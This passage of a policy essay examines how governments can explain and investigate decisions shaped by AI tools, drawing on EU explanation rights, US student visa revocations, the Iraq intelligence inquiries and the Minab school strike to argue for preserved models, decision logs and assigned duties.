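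But the rules test whether the stated reasons are true, and don't require the ministry to say how it came to suspect him. If the notice mentions only the payment, Marin may spend months proving that he has never met the diplomat, when a copy of his passport would have exposed the error. The rules also can't detect a tool that searches one country's businessmen more thoroughly than another's, since every person it finds might have made a real payment. A better notice would read something like this:

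> On 3 March you transferred €40,000 to a company that belongs to a foreign diplomat. A computer search of company registers linked the payment to you by name. We have not confirmed the payer's date of birth. If you are not the payer, you can send proof of your identity, and an official who did not work on your case will review it within 14 days.

Reading that notice before sending it might also prompt an official to confirm the date of birth.

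### The American programme to revoke student visas

In March 2025 the US government began revoking the visas of foreign students over pro-Palestinian protests and speech. The press reported that month that the State Department would use AI to find these students, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Associations of academics sued, alleging that the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025).

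The trial evidence described a cruder method. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a later case that relied on the same evidence, the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that a team at Immigration and Customs Enforcement reviewed about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* mentions tips from a second group, Betar. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the names, or under 250 people, and these reports went to the State Department. The court's account of how the team reviewed the names doesn't mention AI.

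The government may still have used AI elsewhere. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* gives a reported figure of more than 300 student visas revoked in the first half of 2025, which is more than the number of reports. Officials could have found the other students with AI, by some other method, or through cases unrelated to protests. On this evidence, the claim that AI chose the students remains an allegation.

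The website affected the students much as a ranking tool would have, because somebody outside the government had chosen whom officials would look at, using criteria the officials had not set. The officials had few criteria of their own. Peter Hatch, whose office produced the reports, received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations". John Armstrong, the senior consular official who wrote recommendations for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called "a common understanding in our culture". An AI model given the same instructions would have had to supply its own definitions, and a student could not have argued that a post fell outside an unwritten rule.

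The students' side has mostly won so far. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled in Massachusetts that the policy violated free speech rights under the First Amendment. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped to bring the case, Young's order of 22 January 2026 declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The order also gave members of two academic associations a fast way to challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* (2026) describes the order as protecting members of those two associations, so even without the suspension, a student outside them would have gained less from it. Both sides have appealed, and the academics filed their appeal brief, AAUP's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*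 (2026), in August.

On 28 August, Judge Noël Wise ruled in California for Stanford's student newspaper and an unnamed foreign student. Wise found it unconstitutional for the government to use its deportation and visa powers against speech (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). Wise declared that two provisions of immigration law violate the First and Fifth Amendments when used to punish protected speech.

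Both rulings concern the government's motive, which was easy to prove because officials had announced it. A student whose visa was revoked because a model misread a sarcastic post would have a harder case. The student would have no speech by the secretary of state to quote, and would need the prompt, the post and the model's output to show what had gone wrong.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

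European law lets people ask how a machine contributed to some decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025 and summarises its ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

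Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court suggested that a company could say how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A ministry could do the same with a counterfactual test like the one on the expulsion file. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

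The right would be very useful to Marin, but it may not apply to the ministry. It covers automated decisions, and a minister signed his listing. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it. Marin could argue that officials who approve nearly every match are doing that. However, the GDPR excludes what EU countries do under the common foreign and security policy, which covers their part in EU sanctions. The EU Council, which adopts the list, must follow a separate regulation with a similar right, so he would do better to ask the Council.

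The judgment may help more people in disputes with their banks, which are subject to the GDPR and use software to compare customers with sanctions lists. If a bank blocked the account of another man named Daniel Marin because he shares the listed man's name, he could demand to know which of his data produced the match. He would still have to show that the block was an automated decision, which would be easier if no employee had reviewed the match first.

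Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR judgment, Article 86 doesn't require an account of how particular data affected the output. A ministry might comply by saying that a tool ranked the applications and an official rejected this one, and by giving the official's reasons.

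The right covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list and none outside it. The list omits export licences, sanctions and expulsions, but it includes visa applications and tools that assess the security risk of people who want to enter the EU or have already entered. A European government that used AI to pick out foreign students for visa revocation would therefore probably owe them an explanation, unless the national security exclusion or another legal exception applied.

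Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left that date unchanged in July 2026 but postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as migration, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. Someone whose visa application a ministry rejects in December 2026 can cite Article 86, but the ministry can reply that its tool is not yet legally high-risk, and a court would have to decide between them.

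### Export refusals and people outside the country

Firms that apply for export licences often get better explanations than people on sanctions lists do. When the US Commerce Department intends to refuse a licence, it must first write to the exporter, give its reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow, and describe any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter then has 20 days to reply. If the department writes that it would approve the sale without the guidance software, for example, the firm knows which fact decided the case and what it could change.

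The foreign buyer usually gets none of this. If an AI tool has confused an Indonesian pump manufacturer with a military supplier, the refusal letter goes to the American exporter. The manufacturer may hear only that the order has fallen through. The exporter may prefer to find another customer rather than contest the refusal, and the same error could block the manufacturer's next order.

| What the person needs | EU sanctions listing | UN al-Qaeda and ISIS list | US visa revoked while abroad | US export refusal |
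|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | After the listing | After the listing | If practicable | In advance, to the exporter only |
| Specific reasons | Required | A summary | Often only the legal ground | Required, within security limits |
| Evidence | Whatever security allows, and judges can see more | States choose what to share | Usually none | Whatever the department discloses |
| Independent reviewer | EU courts | The Ombudsperson | None | A senior official in the same department |
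| Power to reverse | The court can annul | A recommendation, which usually takes effect | Only the government | The senior official can reverse |

Students who are abroad when the government revokes their visas are in the weakest position to contest the decision. US law bars courts from reviewing a visa revocation except in deportation proceedings where the revocation is the only ground. A student in California may therefore get a hearing if the government tries to deport them, but a student who was visiting family in Jordan when the visa was revoked can't be deported and so has no hearing in which to object. That student can apply for a new visa, but the same AI tool may flag the application.

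Location matters less under EU sanctions law, which allowed Kadi to sue from outside Europe. In the United States, anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list can ask for removal, but courts have often held that foreigners without property or a presence in the country can't claim the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Marin has a bank account in the country that froze it, which would help him in such a court. Someone the same tool had matched by mistake, but who had no money there, might have no case.

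People who have no court to hear their case can ask their own government to raise it, but that government may have little interest in doing so. Marin's government has just lost two diplomats over the same file and may prefer not to draw attention to their finances. A ministry could offer such people a review by an official who had no part in the decision, whether or not the law requires it. For a mistaken match, the review might need only a passport and a date of birth. A review would be much less useful against a deliberate decision, because the reviewer would still work for the minister who made it.

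## Investigating a decision that went wrong

A year after the expulsion, the ministry learns that a third state forged the intercepted message, and that the D. Marin who paid the diplomat's company was not Daniel Marin. An inquiry has to find out how the forgery and the mistaken match reached the minister, and who should answer for them. Governments have often investigated failures by human analysts. Some of the best-documented concern the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

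### Two inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq

Britain and the United States invaded Iraq after their intelligence agencies judged that it had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. In the same week of February 2004, the British government and President Bush each ordered a review of the intelligence. The British committee of five, under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported that July. The American commission of nine, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, took almost fourteen months.

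Neither inquiry could compel anyone to testify, so each depended on an instruction from the top of government that officials cooperate. Both read the agencies' secret files. The American commission also saw items from the president's daily intelligence briefing, which the White House had refused to show the Senate's intelligence committee.

Butler's committee worked backwards from the government's public dossier of September 2002, comparing it with the secret assessments behind it, and those assessments with the original reports from agents. This showed where caveats had disappeared. The government claimed in the dossier that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but didn't explain that this probably referred to battlefield munitions. The committee also found that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had kept one important report from the defence analysts best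 able to judge it. MI6 withdrew the report in 2003.

The inquiries had more trouble establishing what people had thought or said. The main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories was a defector code-named Curveball, whom some CIA officers distrusted. One of them told the American commission that he had warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before the United States presented the claim to the UN. Tenet disputed this, and the commission could only report both accounts. Both inquiries concluded that analysts had assumed Iraq was hiding weapons because it had hidden them before. This explanation is convincing, but nobody could rerun 2002 without the assumption to see whether the analysts would have judged differently.

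The two reports did little to settle who should answer for the failure. Butler's committee blamed no individual, and recommended that the official who had chaired the assessments committee still become head of MI6. The American commission called the intelligence "dead wrong", but had no authority to examine how politicians had used it. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which started in 2009 and reported in 2016, gave a fuller account of Britain's decision to go to war. It drew on more than 150,000 government documents.

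### What an inquiry into a model needs in addition

The expulsion inquiry would begin the same way, with the decision record and interviews with the officer, the adviser and the minister. It would also need a working copy of the model version the officer used. With that, it could rerun the analysis without the forged message, which Butler couldn't do.

Even if a contract made the supplier keep each version for two years, that might not be long enough. Butler reported 22 months after the British dossier, and the American commission reported 29 months after the main American assessment of October 2002. Chilcot's report came almost fourteen years after the dossier and the assessment. A better rule would require the supplier, once somebody reports a serious failure, to keep the version until the inquiry releases it.

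The inquiry needs the data as well as the model. If an official corrects Marin's entry in the ministry's database as soon as the mistake is found, a later rerun will produce the right answer and the tool will seem to have worked correctly. The ministry therefore has to copy the database and the search index before anyone repairs them. The logs should also show which warnings appeared on the officer's screen, whether the officer dismissed them and which documents the officer opened. Such logs would have settled the dispute about Tenet's telephone call if the warning had gone through the system.

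The supplier will hold some of the evidence. Investigators may need to know how it trained the model, what faults other customers had reported and whether an engineer changed a filter in the week of the decision. The contract has to give them access to the supplier's records and engineers, including after the contract ends. Suppliers will reasonably object that this exposes trade secrets, but investigators with security clearance could do the work on the supplier's premises.

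Investigators may need a supplier's help after its relations with the government have broken down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in September that all work on the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, had left Anthropic's models "months ago". By then, Anthropic and the department were in court over the department's decision to label the company a security risk. An investigator who wanted to test how Claude had behaved inside Maven at the start of the year would have to rebuild the old system with help from a company that was suing the department.

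### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media have given higher figures. The strike was a military targeting decision, and no foreign ministry is known to have taken part in it, but it is the most serious recent case in which people have demanded to know afterwards what an AI system contributed.

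Palantir's Maven program combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it also uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

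The first accounts pointed to human error rather than the software. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists over many years, saying they had missed changes visible in satellite images and that an internet search could have revealed the school.

By September the emphasis had shifted to the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that it had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Some analysts had noticed the new walls, separate entrances and playground, but this information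 never reached the main targeting database. The inquiry also criticised cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

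These accounts come from anonymous officials, but they conflict less than the headlines suggest. If someone had corrected the database, the strike would probably not have happened, with or without AI. Even with the database wrong, slower methods might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average gives an idea of the pressure, though not of the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and many targets had been on file for years.

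Three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", which makes it harder to blame the software alone. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. By displaying correct warnings, the platform did part of its job. More automation might even have helped, and some targeting experts now want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

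### What the parties have said, and what is still secret

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in March "we're still investigating", and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment on whether AI had a role. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He plausibly didn't know, since a supplier may not see how a military customer uses its model on a classified network. Without that knowledge, Anthropic couldn't have investigated by itself.

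An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted a report in April. Cohen found in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that Central Command had kept the report since then and let only a handful of officers see what the witnesses had said. Commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran therefore couldn't learn from it. A standard review of all the relevant intelligence had not begun by early July. One official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said that both could have been done at the same time.

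Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told an interviewer that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. By contrast, the military released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages within seven months of its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

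A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions on 17 September. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, says the mission interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers other events in Iran, and used satellite images, video and munitions analysis. The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Evidence like the mission's can show which building the missiles were aimed at, but not what the person who approved the target saw on screen. To establish that, outsiders need Maven's logs, the database entry as it stood on 28 February and the approver's testimony,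 none of which the Pentagon has published.

### What carries over to diplomacy

A foreign ministry could repeat most of the reported failures in decisions that don't involve military force. A sanctions database can list a company under an owner who sold it years ago, and a minister in a hurry can ignore a note about the error. The head of the department under investigation may also receive the report first and withhold it.

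Diplomatic failures can be harder for outsiders to reconstruct because they may leave no physical evidence. The strike left a ruined building, missile fragments and witnesses, so outsiders could establish a good deal without American help. When an AI summary leaves out two cables, the only evidence is in the ministry's own systems, and if the ministry deletes the logs, there may be nothing to find. But a ministry can often reverse its mistake once it knows about it.

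The journalist Kelsey Atherton argues that automation makes work "opaque and then invisible", and that agencies need to have tools for forensic investigation in place before errors happen. Atherton makes this argument in *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*, an interview in The Foreign Service Journal, which the American diplomats' union publishes.

### Who answers for an error that nobody intended

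Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. On his account, it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from data and experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it, and blaming either of them would be unjust. He concluded that a society has to give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility can't account for some of the harms they cause.

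Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the wrong person will get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with confusing instruments.

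Both arguments apply to the expulsion. Nobody at the ministry or the supplier could have predicted that the country's name would affect the model's output so strongly. The desk officer is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the memo. The public comments about Minab carry the same risk. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but the person who approved the target relied on a record that others had left out of date and worked to a timetable that more senior people had set.

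The most practical reply to Matthias is that governments can assign duties before anything goes wrong. People may not be able to predict a particular output, but they control whether to use the model, for which tasks and with what checks.

| Who | Duty before the decision | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Approving official | Read the documents that matter most and act on warnings | The log shows unopened documents or a dismissed alert |
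| Minister | Limit the tool to suitable tasks and give staff time to check | Deadlines that nobody could meet, or cuts to the staff who check |
| The system's owner in the ministry | Test the tool, keep its data current and keep the logs | Missing tests or entries years out of date |
| Vendor | Disclose known faults and changes, and preserve old versions | An undisclosed fault or a deleted version |

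If the press accounts are right, Minab is a poor example of Matthias's gap. Somebody had a duty to update the database, somebody chose to bypass the warnings and somebody cut the staff, but the public can't find out who they were. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish having nobody to blame from having nobody who will explain to the public.

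Assigned duties don't fully close the gap. Everyone in the table might do their job and the model might still leave out the two cables. Nobody may deserve punishment then, but the ministry can still apologise, reverse the decision and pay compensation. Assigned duties can also create a crumple zone. For example, an officer with 40 cables and an hour can't verify all AI output, but a rule requiring it would let an inquiry blame them for the errors they missed. Inquiries should hold people only to duties that they had the time, information and authority to carry out.

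### Whether to promise witnesses that they won't be punished

People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet, so air accident investigators separate the search for causes from the search for blame. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators send a preliminary report to the other states involved within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. Manufacturers help with the technical work, but their lawyers may not take part. AI suppliers might cooperate more readily on similar terms.

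This approach suits the fault in the expulsion case. An officer who might say nothing to a disciplinary panel might admit to the inquiry, "I never opened the message, because the summary looked fine", and the same is probably true of hundreds of colleagues.

It is much less suitable when someone has knowingly ignored a warning. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the findings on Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions. The victims' families also want a judgement. Some have testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to *'They never came home'* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. However, an Iranian court has little chance of making American officers attend.

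The US Air Force separates learning from discipline by running two investigations after a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and bars commanders from using witness statements for discipline. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence and publishes a report. A foreign ministry could do the same on a smaller scale. A technical team would rerun the model and interview staff in confidence, then, within days, warn every desk that uses the tool. An investigator from outside the ministry would use the logs and new interviews to decide who had neglected a duty. The promise of confidentiality shouldn't protect anyone who deletes the logs.
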